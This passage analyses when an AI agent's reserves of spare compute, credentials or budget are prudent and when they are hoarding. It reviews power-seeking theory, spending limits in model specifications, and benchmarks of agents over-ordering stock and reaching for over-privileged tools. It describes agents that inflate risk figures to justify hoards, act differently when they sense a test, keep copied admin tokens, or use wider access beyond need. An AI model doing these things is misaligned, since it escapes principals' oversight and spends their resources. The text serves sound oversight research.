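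An incorrect failure probability can reverse the conclusion even if the simulation is perfect. A spare that works 90% of the time has a net value of $104 at a failure rate of 8% and −$4 at 2%. A tester who isn't sure which rate is closer to the truth should report the break-even rate, about 2.2%, and let the principal judge whether failures are more common than that. Someone other than the agent should also estimate the failure rate, because an agent that wants a spare can justify it by choosing a high enough rate.

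The agent may also notice that it is in a test. If nodes fail in half of its jobs, it could infer that it is in a simulation or that its machines are unusually bad, and rent more spares than it would in real work. The agent chooses its spare before the job starts, so the tester can avoid giving this clue. The tester lets the agent choose under ordinary conditions, then copies the simulation and continues one copy with a failure and the other without. If the agent keeps no memory between tests, it won't have seen an unusual failure rate when it chooses.

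This doesn't help if the agent recognises the test from something else, such as artificial file names, or if it handles the failure more carefully than it would in real work. Suppose it recovers the job on the spare in 90% of tests but only half of real failures. The tester would value the spare at $50 when it is worth $10. Real failures are too rare to measure the spare's value precisely, but they can reveal a gap this large. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of five or fewer successful recoveries in ten real failures would be less than 0.2%. An agent would usually encounter ten failures in about 200 jobs.

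## Telling a prudent reserve from a hoard

A reviewer will seldom have a simulation for every reserve an agent holds. More often, the reviewer has a list of the agent's holdings and the agent's reasons for them. The theory suggests five questions to ask about each item:

- Did the agent name a contingency, with a probability and a loss?
- Is the last unit worth its holding cost?
- Does the holding shrink when the risk falls or the holding cost rises?
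- Does the agent release the reserve when the uncertainty ends?
- Did the agent disclose the reserve, and did someone with the authority approve it?

Two earlier examples, both hedges, show how these tests work. The spare node costs $40 and covers a 5% chance of losing $2,000, so it is worth $60 after its cost. The independent fallback credential covers a 2% chance that the agent can't log in to file a report, which would cost $1,000. The risk of theft costs $10 a day on average, so the credential is worth $10 after that cost. But an honest agent, which tries to hold only what its principal would want, can fail any of the five tests, and a hoarding agent, which holds as much as it can justify, can pass them all.

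### Naming the contingency and counting the last unit

For the node, the agent can cite the cluster's failure records and the cost of repeating the job. For the credential, it can cite the login failure, the deadline and the penalty. An answer such as "for resilience" fails the test because nobody can calculate anything from it.

An honest agent may still have to give a vague answer. For example, an agent that buys a changeable ticket in case something goes wrong with a trip has no single probability to report. If the reviewer rejects every reserve that lacks a probability, the agent will lose its most flexible reserves first.

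A hoarding agent can justify a reserve just by claiming a high enough failure rate, such as 3% for the $40 spare. One such claim is almost impossible to refute, but the reviewer can check many together. If the agent has justified 200 reserves, each with a different 5% risk, about ten of those contingencies should have occurred. If the risks are independent and the figures are accurate, the chance that one or none occurred is about 1 in 2,500.

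The test of the last unit applies the marginal rule from the expected-value calculation: the unit should prevent an expected loss at least as large as its holding cost. A second spare node that prevents an expected loss of $20 fails if it costs more than that to hold, and a second fallback credential fails if it would stop working whenever the first did. An honest agent can appear to fail when a provider sells nodes only in pairs. If a pair costs $70 and prevents an expected loss of $120, it is worth buying. The second node then has no holding cost, because the agent would save nothing by giving it up. A reviewer who splits the bill evenly will instead charge $35 to a node worth $20 and wrongly call it excess.

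A hoarding agent can pass the test by justifying each reserve separately. Suppose it runs ten jobs at once, each with its own spare node. Each spare costs $40 and prevents an expected loss of $100, so each one passes. But the jobs could share spares. If failures are independent and each job loses at most one node, a third shared spare would help only if at least three nodes failed. The chance of that is about 1.2%, which makes the third spare worth $23, less than it costs, so the agent should hold two spares instead of ten. To find the excess, the reviewer has to apply the test to all the agent's holdings together.

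### Watching the holding change

If the agent moves to machines with a 1% failure rate, or if the rent rises to $120, it should give up the spare node. If the penalty for a late report falls to $200, the credential prevents an expected loss of only $4, so the agent should give it up too.

Small changes in risk often don't change how much an agent should hold. When the failure rate falls from 5% to 3%, the spare is still worth $60 before its cost, so an honest agent keeps it and appears not to respond. A hoarding agent might hold five spares at a 5% failure rate and three at 3%. It responds in the right direction, but it started with too many.

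Economists meet this difficulty when they study why companies hold cash. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, explained how holding cash can serve managers at shareholders' expense. He defined free cash flow as the money left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like to receive this money, but paying it out shrinks the resources managers control and makes them more likely to need new capital, which investors provide only after examining the managers' plans. Similarly, an agent with a large enough buffer can avoid asking its principal for money and answering the questions that would follow. Jensen's remedy was debt, which commits managers to paying cash out.

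The competing explanation is precaution. In *The Determinants and Implications of Corporate Cash Holdings*, Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999) examined publicly traded American companies from 1971 to 1994. Companies with riskier cash flows and better growth opportunities held more cash relative to their other assets. Large companies and those with high credit ratings, which can raise money easily, held less. This is what a prudent holder would do, because a reserve is worth less to someone who can get the resource on demand.

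Companies that did well built up more cash than the researchers' model of shareholders' interests predicted. But there was little sign that this excess quickly increased investment or takeovers. Sharp changes in a company's excess cash came mainly from operating losses, so much of the money seems to have met the kind of need a reserve is for.

The average ratio of cash to assets at American industrial companies more than doubled between 1980 and 2006, a trend that looks like hoarding. Bates, Kahle and Stulz, in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?* (2009), found that cash flows had become riskier over the period, and that companies held smaller inventories and did more research and development. They found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and shareholders had contributed. A reviewer who sees an agent's reserves double should therefore check first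 whether its tasks have become riskier.

These studies don't fully separate the two motives. A manager who wants to protect their own job also has a reason to hold more cash when the business is risky, since losses would bring in outside investors who would question the manager's decisions. Either motive would therefore lead to the same response to risk. Researchers also usually measure excess by comparing a company's holdings with those of similar companies, so if every manager hoarded to the same degree, no company would appear to have an excess. A reviewer who judged an agent by comparing it with other copies of the same model would miss shared hoarding for the same reason.

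### Release and disclosure

A spare node is no longer useful as insurance once the job is over, nor is a fallback credential after the deadline. But it can be hard for an outsider to tell when the uncertainty has ended. Suppose a job finishes in the evening, and there is a 20% chance that the principal will ask for a rerun the next morning, when a new spare would cost $50 more. Keeping the node overnight costs $5 and avoids an average of $10 in extra costs, but a reviewer who looks only at when the job finished will think the agent kept it too long. The agent can prevent this misunderstanding by stating in advance what will end the need, such as the principal accepting the results.

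A hoarding agent can release every reserve on time and acquire another a minute later for a new reason. After 30 tasks, it will have released 30 reserves promptly but almost never been without one. The reviewer should therefore also check how much the agent held over the whole period. If a reserve was a password, the reviewer should check that the issuer cancelled it, because the agent may delete one copy and still have another in its notes.

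An honest agent may fail to disclose a reserve because it doesn't know the reserve exists, as when a cloud service automatically adds a standby node. A hoarding agent may disclose everything in a long initial request that a busy user approves without reading. The user's approval determines whether the agent may hold the reserve, but it is poor evidence that the reserve is worth holding.

Passing several tests offers limited reassurance, because an agent can pass most of them with one false figure. An agent that exaggerates the failure rate has named a contingency and made the last unit it holds look worthwhile. If it lowers the rate slightly whenever the machines improve, it also appears to respond to risk. This is another reason for someone other than the agent to estimate the failure rate.

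### Contingencies that can justify anything

The most serious objection to this approach is that an agent can always imagine a disaster bad enough to justify a reserve. A $40 spare breaks even against a one-in-a-million chance of losing $40 million, or a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $40 billion. Experience can't settle such claims, because n jobs without a failure are still reasonably consistent with failure rates of up to about 3/n. Ruling out a one-in-a-million risk would therefore take about three million jobs without a failure.

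A remote disaster can count against a reserve as well as for it. Suppose an agent wants to keep an administrator's credential for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a $100 million loss, so keeping it is worth $100 on average. A thief with the same credential might cause an equally large loss. Unless the agent has some evidence that the rescue is more likely than the theft, the two possibilities cancel and the agent can decide by the ordinary calculation. Some reserves against rare disasters are still clearly justified, such as a nuclear plant's emergency generators. Power cuts happen, engineers know what the generators would do in one, and the generators have no equally likely way of causing a similar disaster.

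The agent also has to explain how the reserve would help. A spare node might be useless in a vaguely described catastrophe, and the calculation should count only the part of the loss that the node would prevent.

An agent's vague claims about risk are easier to check when it has to combine them. If it lists 50 independent contingencies, each with a 5% chance of occurring in a given job, it implies that at least one will occur in about 92% of its jobs. The principal can compare that figure with experience, even if they can't check any single contingency.

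A rule that ignored every risk below 1% would reject a $40 spare that protects against a 0.1% chance of losing $200,000, even though that spare is worth more than the one in the running example. In some cases, it works better to cap the size of the loss used in the calculation. A principal whose whole balance is $2,500 can't lose more than that, so a $40 spare is worth holding only if the loss it prevents has at least a 1.6% chance of happening, leaving aside risk aversion. The cap shouldn't apply to harm to other people, which can be far larger than anything the principal owns.

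I think the best way to handle an extreme risk is for the agent to report it to its principal, who can compare it with the risks in other tasks and decide whether to hold a reserve for all of them. If 1,000 agents instead each spend $40 on protection against the same remote disaster, their organisation pays $40,000 for what may be one shared need.

### Useful for the task, or useful for anything

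A reserve can be worth its cost for the assigned task and also make the agent more capable of pursuing other goals. Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, give a way to measure that wider usefulness. They define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out their formula. Each goal is a reward function R, which gives a score to every state the agent might be in. The agent's power in state s is

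Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the best total score the agent could achieve for that goal from state s, and E is the average over goals. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count compared with earlier ones. Subtracting R(s) removes credit for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

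Suppose the agent is about to settle permanently into one of several states, and each state's score for a random goal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. With one state available, the agent's power is 1/2, the average score. With two, it can pick the better one for each goal, and its power rises to 2/3. With three, its power is 3/4. Adding the second state raises the agent's power even though the agent would ignore that state for half of all goals.

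Kreps's value of flexibility and Turner and colleagues' measure of power are both averages of best results. Kreps counts only tastes that the person choosing might turn out to have, while Turner and colleagues also count goals that nobody has assigned to the agent. The same unused option can therefore have an option value for a principal that is very different from the amount it adds to the agent's power.

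Suppose an agent has to repair one code repository and can choose between two fallback credentials. One works only for that repository and the other works for every system in the organisation. Consider 100 goals the agent might have, including the assigned one:

| Fallback credential | Gain for the assigned task | Gain for each of the other 99 goals | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repository | $20 | $0 | $0.20 |
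| Whole organisation | $20 | $10 | $10.10 |

The narrow credential and the organisation-wide one are equally good for the repair. But the organisation-wide credential adds about 50 times as much to what the agent could do in general, and almost none of that helps with the principal's task. If both were available on the same terms, choosing the wider one would be a sign of hoarding. The choice is weaker evidence if the narrow credential would have taken an hour to arrange.

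A reserve can be useful for many purposes without being a hoard. A principal could replace a cash buffer with a payment card that works only with one courier, but the card couldn't pay an unexpected customs fee. How far to restrict a reserve depends on how much the principal values that flexibility and how much harm the agent could do with it.

### How well the theorems predict resource-seeking

If almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources, a reviewer should start out suspicious of every reserve. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests that premise for agents that maximise expected utility but whose goals are unknown. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

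If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. An all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power may extend the range of lotteries open to the agent in every direction. If it does, almost any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will strictly prefer to have the resource, and will accept some loss or risk to get it. Tarsney cautions that assuming a resource helps with every goal is a considerable idealisation.

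Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. An agent that spends $40 on a spare node can no longer spend that money on something else. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. In a four-outcome version of the example in his proof, an agent in one position can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other position, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

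An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it is certain to avoid the bad outcome there and has only a 5/6 chance of avoiding it in the second. The second position is better for an agent that wants only one particular outcome, since it raises the chance of getting it from 1/3 to 1/2. A reserve usually resembles the power to rule something out, so it appeals most to an agent that would be content as long as the worst didn't happen. Many agents doing ordinary work for a principal fit that description.

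Tarsney concludes that these results predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with that much power. They may predict relatively little about agents in a world where others also hold power and seeking more of it has significant drawbacks. A spare node doesn't bring an agent close to absolute power, so his results give little reason to expect that a particular agent will hoard nodes.

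Thorstad, who is more critical, separates three claims: that a resource would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, positions with more options give an agent more power. They also conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad says they offer no extended argument for this.

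Thorstad's main objection to the proof is that it counts possible goals as if nobody had designed the agent. An agent that is shut down stays in one state forever, while one that keeps running can reach many, so most reward functions favour continuing to run. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents should now choose to go to Dreamland. Either this prediction is good and the danger has an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

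Thorstad objects to the argument that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity, which requires far more than a tendency to keep too many spares. His objections don't rule out that tendency. A reviewer can learn more about it from an agent's incentives, such as a performance score that leaves out most of the rent on spares, than from theorems about random goals.

### Charging for what an agent could do

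Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) turned a related measure into a restraint, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Their concern was an agent with a badly specified goal, such as a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment before anyone can correct it. The agent receives its usual reward minus a penalty for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, its score for an action is

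reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|.

Qᵢ is the best result the agent could expect for goal i after taking the action or doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. The method produced cautious behaviour even with randomly generated goals.

The penalty applies as soon as the agent acquires a reserve, because the agent could then achieve more, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent later uses the reserve. Suppose each of the two repository credentials gains the principal $10 after its holding cost, and λ is 1. The narrow credential then scores $9.80 and the organisation-wide one scores −$0.10, so the agent takes the narrow one. Unlike a penalty for leaving reserves unused, this one gives the agent no reason to use a spare needlessly. But if λ were above 50, the agent would refuse even the narrow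 credential, and its principal would lose a good hedge.

The formula is less helpful once the agent has the credential. From then on, doing nothing means keeping it, so the agent incurs no further penalty for holding it another year. Returning it would reduce what the agent could achieve, and because the penalty treats reductions like increases, the agent would be penalized a second time. A developer using this method to control reserves could penalize only increases. Expiry dates would also help. A credential that expires after an hour is useful for fewer goals, so acquiring it carries a smaller penalty, and it lapses without any action by the agent.

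### Permission is a separate question

An agent may have no right to hold a reserve even when the benefits outweigh the risks. Suppose an agent finds an administrator's token in a configuration file and keeps a copy in case its own login fails. Even if the copy would prevent more harm than it risked, nobody gave the agent that access. Permission also doesn't make a reserve worthwhile. If a principal approves $500 for spare nodes and that covers 12, the agent may hold all 12, but the last ten may still be a waste of money.

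OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, prohibits a model from adopting goals of its own, such as accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources. The model may consider such goals only where they are strictly a means to following its instructions. The document also prohibits acquiring resources, which it classes as a high-risk activity, unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it.

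The same document encourages some reserves. Before an irreversible step, a model should try to limit the damage if its plan fails or someone shuts it down partway, for example by backing up the current state. These rules are consistent, because a backup of the files an agent is already working on protects the principal without extending the agent's reach. Renting a spare node falls somewhere between a prudent reserve and a hoard. It spends the principal's money, which the document lists as a side effect, so it should stay within limits the agent and user have agreed on.

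The document calls these limits a scope of autonomy. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop to ask. It can be a record of a maximum cost, the permitted tools and a deadline, and it must include a time after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. In one example, an agent booking a trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. If it books everything for $3,400, it can use the remaining $600 to deal with a problem within those 24 hours, but it isn't entitled to the money afterwards.

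An agent must keep to its scope even when going outside it seems to be in the user's interest, and should ask for a wider scope instead. It will therefore sometimes go without a good hedge because nobody is available to approve it. If it could hold anything it judged worth holding, its permission would depend on its own estimates, and a hoarding agent could choose estimates that justified its hoard.

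OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version organises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the London example still has its $4,000 and 24-hour limits, which the model must not exceed even to serve the user's interests. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the rule on controlling side effects, which users previously could not override, is now a user-level default with clearer guidance on authorisation.

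In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that change because a user can explicitly override a user-level rule, but he considers the two versions similar in practice. He also points to a new instruction that the model shouldn't get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. This instruction would cover an agent that was refused a spare credential and had a second agent hold it.

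### Who should judge the need

An agent often knows more about its immediate needs than its principal does. It can see that a node is overheating or that a password expires in an hour, and the chance to act may pass before the principal reads a request. Requests also take up the principal's time. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* warns that a scope so narrow that it requires constant confirmation could train users to approve everything automatically.

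The argument against giving an agent discretion over its reserves is that it would be judging its own case, and its mistakes may not stay small. Employees who overestimate a risk do so to different degrees, but 10,000 copies of one model may all make the same error. If each rents a needless $40 node, their principals lose $400,000 in total, and other customers may find no nodes left. An attacker could also exploit this discretion by planting a message that the agent's login is about to fail and that it should save another.

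Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, discusses the general choice between rules and judgement. Rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and don't depend on trusting whoever follows them, but they can lead to bad results in unforeseen situations. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, but thinks rules make most sense when mistakes would be severe, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

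Applied to reserves, those conditions separate the node from the credential. Suppose an agent proposes 100 spare nodes, of which 80 gain the principal $60 each and 20 are useless and lose $40 each. It also proposes 100 fallback credentials, of which 80 gain $10 each and 20 are so exposed that they lose $500 each on average. Checking a proposal takes $10 of the principal's time and catches every bad one:

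| Who decides | 100 spare nodes | 100 fallback credentials |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | $4,000 | −$9,200 |
| The principal, case by case | $3,800 | −$200 |
| A rule against all of them | $0 | $0 |

The agent makes the same share of mistakes with nodes as with credentials. Its mistakes with nodes cost less than the time needed to catch them, so the principal should set a budget and let the agent decide within it. With credentials, even perfect checking costs more than the good credentials are worth, so the principal should forbid standing fallbacks by default. If missing the deadline would cost much more, each good credential might gain $50 instead of $10. Checking every request would then be worth $3,000, while leaving the decision to the agent would still lose $6,000.

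## How current AI agents handle reserves, budgets and spare permissions

How much discretion an agent should have over its reserves depends on its judgement. Researchers have tested parts of that judgement in language models, including how much stock the models order when demand is uncertain, how well they forecast their own costs, and whether they use more powerful tools than a task needs.

### Ordering stock when demand is uncertain

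In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B a newsvendor problem that earlier researchers had given to people. These models are now old, so the results may not hold for newer ones. Each model ordered goods that sold for 12 francs and were worthless if left over. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. After each of 15 rounds, the model received figures for demand and its profit.

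The best order is 225 if each unit costs 3 francs and 75 if it costs 9. These were the average orders:

| | Units cost 3 francs | Units cost 9 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People in the earlier experiment | 177 | 134 |

The models' orders stayed close to average demand, about 150, so they ordered too little when running out was more expensive than having leftovers and too much when leftovers were more expensive. LLaMA-8B even ordered slightly more when units were expensive.

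Ordering too much reduced expected profit far more than ordering too little did here. At a cost of 3 francs, ordering 182 instead of 225 lowers expected profit from 1,017 francs to 979. At 9 francs, ordering 175 instead of 75 turns an expected profit of 114 francs into an expected loss of 84. The average human order of 134 would have given an expected profit of about 46 francs.

An agent that sized its reserves this way would hold too little against serious losses and too much against minor ones. It might do even worse with rare contingencies. In the running example, the job needs an average of only 0.05 spare nodes, so an agent that stayed close to the average would rent none, although the best number is one. This extrapolates from the experiment, in which every round had some demand.

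The models learned little from their results. In five of the six combinations of model and cost, the gap between the model's order and the best one widened over the 15 rounds. GPT-4 improved by about two units a round in one version with a different pattern of demand. Fifteen rounds is a short time to learn from experience, but the models had the prices and the range of demand from the start, so they could have calculated the best order in the first round.

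Supplying the formula helped. In a version with demand between 901 and 1,200 and a best order of 1,125, GPT-4o ordered an average of 1,126 using the formula. GPT-4 averaged 1,112 and LLaMA-8B only 1,002. Liu, Chen and Zhong conclude that GPT-4, which they consider more sophisticated, did worse than GPT-4o because it overthought the problem. The results without the formula don't support such a general claim, since GPT-4 was about six units closer to the best order when units were cheap and GPT-4o was about six units closer when they were expensive. There is stronger support for the practical lesson that a developer should give the agent the formula, or a program that applies it, instead of relying on the agent's own estimate.

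Most of the five models in *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also ordered too close to the average. The researchers score this bias on a scale where 0 is the best order and 1 is average demand. If the best order is 225 and average demand is 150, a score of 0.4 means an order of 195. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4, Qwen-2.5-72B about 0.7 and GPT-4o between 0.9 and 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 1.4, meaning it ordered less than average demand when it should have ordered more. Only Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no such bias. A prompt that encouraged deliberate reasoning lowered Qwen's score to about 0.25, so the bias may depend partly on how the developer words the prompt.

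The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether models overreact to the latest demand. After its largest errors, GPT-4o moved its next order towards the last round's demand at least 83% of the time in Liu, Chen and Zhong's main version, compared with 38% or less for people. Zhao and colleagues found that their models overreacted less than people do. The results may differ because Liu, Chen and Zhong counted any move towards the last demand, however small, while Zhao and colleagues measured how closely orders followed it. A model that always adjusts slightly towards the last demand would look very reactive by the first method and much less so by the second. This matters for reserves because an overreacting agent would give up its spare after one quiet job and rent several after one failure.

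### More stock without more protection

Another task in *AIM-Bench* is closer to holding a reserve. The model manages stock that carries over from one period to the next, with uncertain demand and delivery times. It pays for every unit left over and every unit it is short.

| Model | Average stock, in periods of demand | Share of periods with a shortage | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
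| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |

Qwen held almost three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 but ran out about as often, and its costs were nearly twice as high. Badly timed orders can cause both excess stock and shortages, because goods that arrive too late to prevent a shortage still add to the stock. DeepSeek-V3 also had higher costs than GPT-4.1, so a reviewer who looked only at how much each model held could mistake Qwen for cautious and DeepSeek-V3 for economical.

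Zhao and colleagues also compare each order with the one that would have been best for the demand that followed, and they consider this comparison more informative than cost or shortages. It separates the models more clearly, but it judges them in hindsight, so average cost over many periods is a fairer test of how well a model sizes its reserves.

Mistakes can grow when agents depend on one another. In the beer game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a producer order from each other in a chain, and each normally sees only its own part. All five models produced a bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each step away from the customer. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the best model at the newsvendor problem, had the worst bullwhip effect, with orders at one step varying 19 to 29 times as much as at the step before. Letting agents see their partners' information reduced Qwen's figure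 from about 14 to 4 in one comparison and from 23 to 11 in another. Agents that share a supply of spare nodes could make the same mistake by treating each other's precautions as real demand.

These were all simulations, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results show errors that a developer should check for in a newer agent, but they don't predict how large those errors will be.

### Forecasting what the rest of a task will cost

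An agent can't tell how much of its budget is a reserve unless it can forecast how much the rest of the task will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested this ability in Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. The models solved box-pushing puzzles, answered research questions, fixed software faults and ran a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks. The researchers recorded each attempt without a budget limit, then replayed it and asked the same model, at each step, to estimate a range for how much more it would use or say that it could not finish within a given budget.

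On all four tasks, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Their ranges were also unreliable. In 16 of the 20 combinations of model and task, fewer than 40% of the ranges contained the true cost, even when the task succeeded. The highest share was about 50%, for Gemini on the warehouse task. Models that were better at a task were only slightly better at forecasting its cost.

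A low spending forecast makes a reserve look larger than it is. Suppose an agent has $500 left and expects to spend $400 more, so it appears to have a $100 buffer. If a sound forecast would be $480, the real buffer is only $20, and the agent would probably run short if it returned the other $80 to its principal.

In attempts that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping as soon as a model judged the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed attempts and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

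Stopping tasks early is worthwhile only if it saves more than the lost successes would have been worth. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks will fail, and each failure uses $1 of computing. If early stopping avoids half of that $40, the principal saves $20. But if it also ends three tasks that would have succeeded, it is worthwhile only if each success is worth less than about $6.67.

Training improved simple judgements more than precise forecasts. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy in predicting whether it would solve a puzzle within budget. After further training, 47% of its predicted ranges contained the true cost, up from 10.5%. Little of the skill transferred between tasks. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score. For total warehouse costs, a simple projection from average spending so far was often about as accurate as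 the models. A developer could give the agent that projection to check its own forecast against.

In the warehouse task, as in a small business, more stock can bring in more revenue but takes up space, and borrowing provides cash now but has to be repaid later. The forecasting scores don't show whether the models kept a sensible amount of cash. The models also made their forecasts while looking back at a finished attempt, so Lin, Wang and colleagues didn't test whether better forecasts would lead an agent to hold better buffers.

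### Budgets that agents leave unspent

An agent may leave most of its budget unspent without meaning to keep a reserve. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini-2.5-Pro difficult questions that required searching the web and reading pages. They limited how often it could do each, and in one version they added a "budget tracker" that showed its used and remaining budget after every step.

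| Limit on searches | Average searches | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.87 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 13.77 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 14.24 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10, with the tracker | 8.48 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

When the agent was allowed 100 searches, it left about 86 unused on average. According to the researchers, it stopped because it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck, and it didn't know how many searches remained. The unused searches therefore weren't a deliberate reserve, though a reviewer could mistake them for one, or for thrift.

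With the tracker and a limit of 100, the agent answered 14.6% of questions correctly, compared with 12.6% without the tracker. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 1.0 and 1.8 points. These gains are fairly small, given that Gemini-2.5-Pro's score varied by about 1.2 points between runs. The tracker also came with advice on how to search at different budget levels, so the count may not have caused all of the improvement.

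The principal paid only for searches the agent made, so the unused ones cost nothing. A high limit is therefore a cheap option, even if the agent rarely needs it. In this experiment, only 0.8% of the questions required a limit above 50.

In one test, Liu, Wang and colleagues told the agent to keep searching whenever it tried to answer with budget remaining. This raised accuracy up to a point, because another search sometimes finds the answer. But telling an agent to use up its $60 cash buffer would recreate the problem of budgets that expire. For reserves like this, the tracker should show how much is left without implying that the agent should spend it.

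### Using a more powerful tool than necessary

Agents may also have a choice of tools with different levels of access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three standard tools and three with greater access, any of which could do the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the ordinary personnel system or write directly to the company database. The first call to each standard tool returned a temporary error, but a second call would work. The tools with greater access always worked the first time.

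The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three standard ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this behavior more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but switched to one after trying one standard tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35.

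In this experiment, the powerful tools work like a fallback credential, and the temporary error is the kind of event a fallback is held for. Many agents used these tools when a retry would have been enough. A retry usually takes so little effort that an agent should attempt one before using wider access. But the agents couldn't know that the second call would always work. In a real system some errors last for hours, and an agent with a deadline and the necessary permission might be right to use a stronger tool. The experiment includes no such tasks, so it doesn't test whether an agent uses its fallback when it should.

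Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce their unnecessary use of powerful tools. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but such use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities. That training still gave a small reward for using a powerful tool once the agent had tried each standard tool, even though a retry would have succeeded, so the model may have partly learned to wait before using the powerful tool.

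### Showing agents how powerful each tool is

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 tasks on eight models. In some runs they labelled each tool with its type of access and a "privilege cost" from 1 to 10. In others they told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. The labels and the instruction were only advice, and the agent could ignore them. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most:

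| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every standard one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved the share of tasks in which the agent used a powerful tool too early, but it usually used one later. In one task, the agent without labels switched to a powerful tool after a single error. With labels, it tried all three standard tools once each and then switched. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and the retry worked. Labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools in three other models too. Yang and colleagues' measure doesn't count these later uses, so it makes labels look more effective than they were.

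The effect came from information about access. When the labels gave each tool's typical response time instead, no model clearly improved and two became significantly worse. The cost figures didn't need to be exact. In a smaller test on two models, replacing 30% of them with random numbers preserved most of the benefit.

Combining the instruction with labels wasn't best for every model. Without either, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of tasks, but it finished only 19.9% of tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction alone raised the share of tasks it finished without a powerful tool from 11.9% to 30.0%, while the instruction with labels raised it only to 20.0%. An agent that never misuses its fallback may still be a poor choice for a principal if it gives up when a retry would work.

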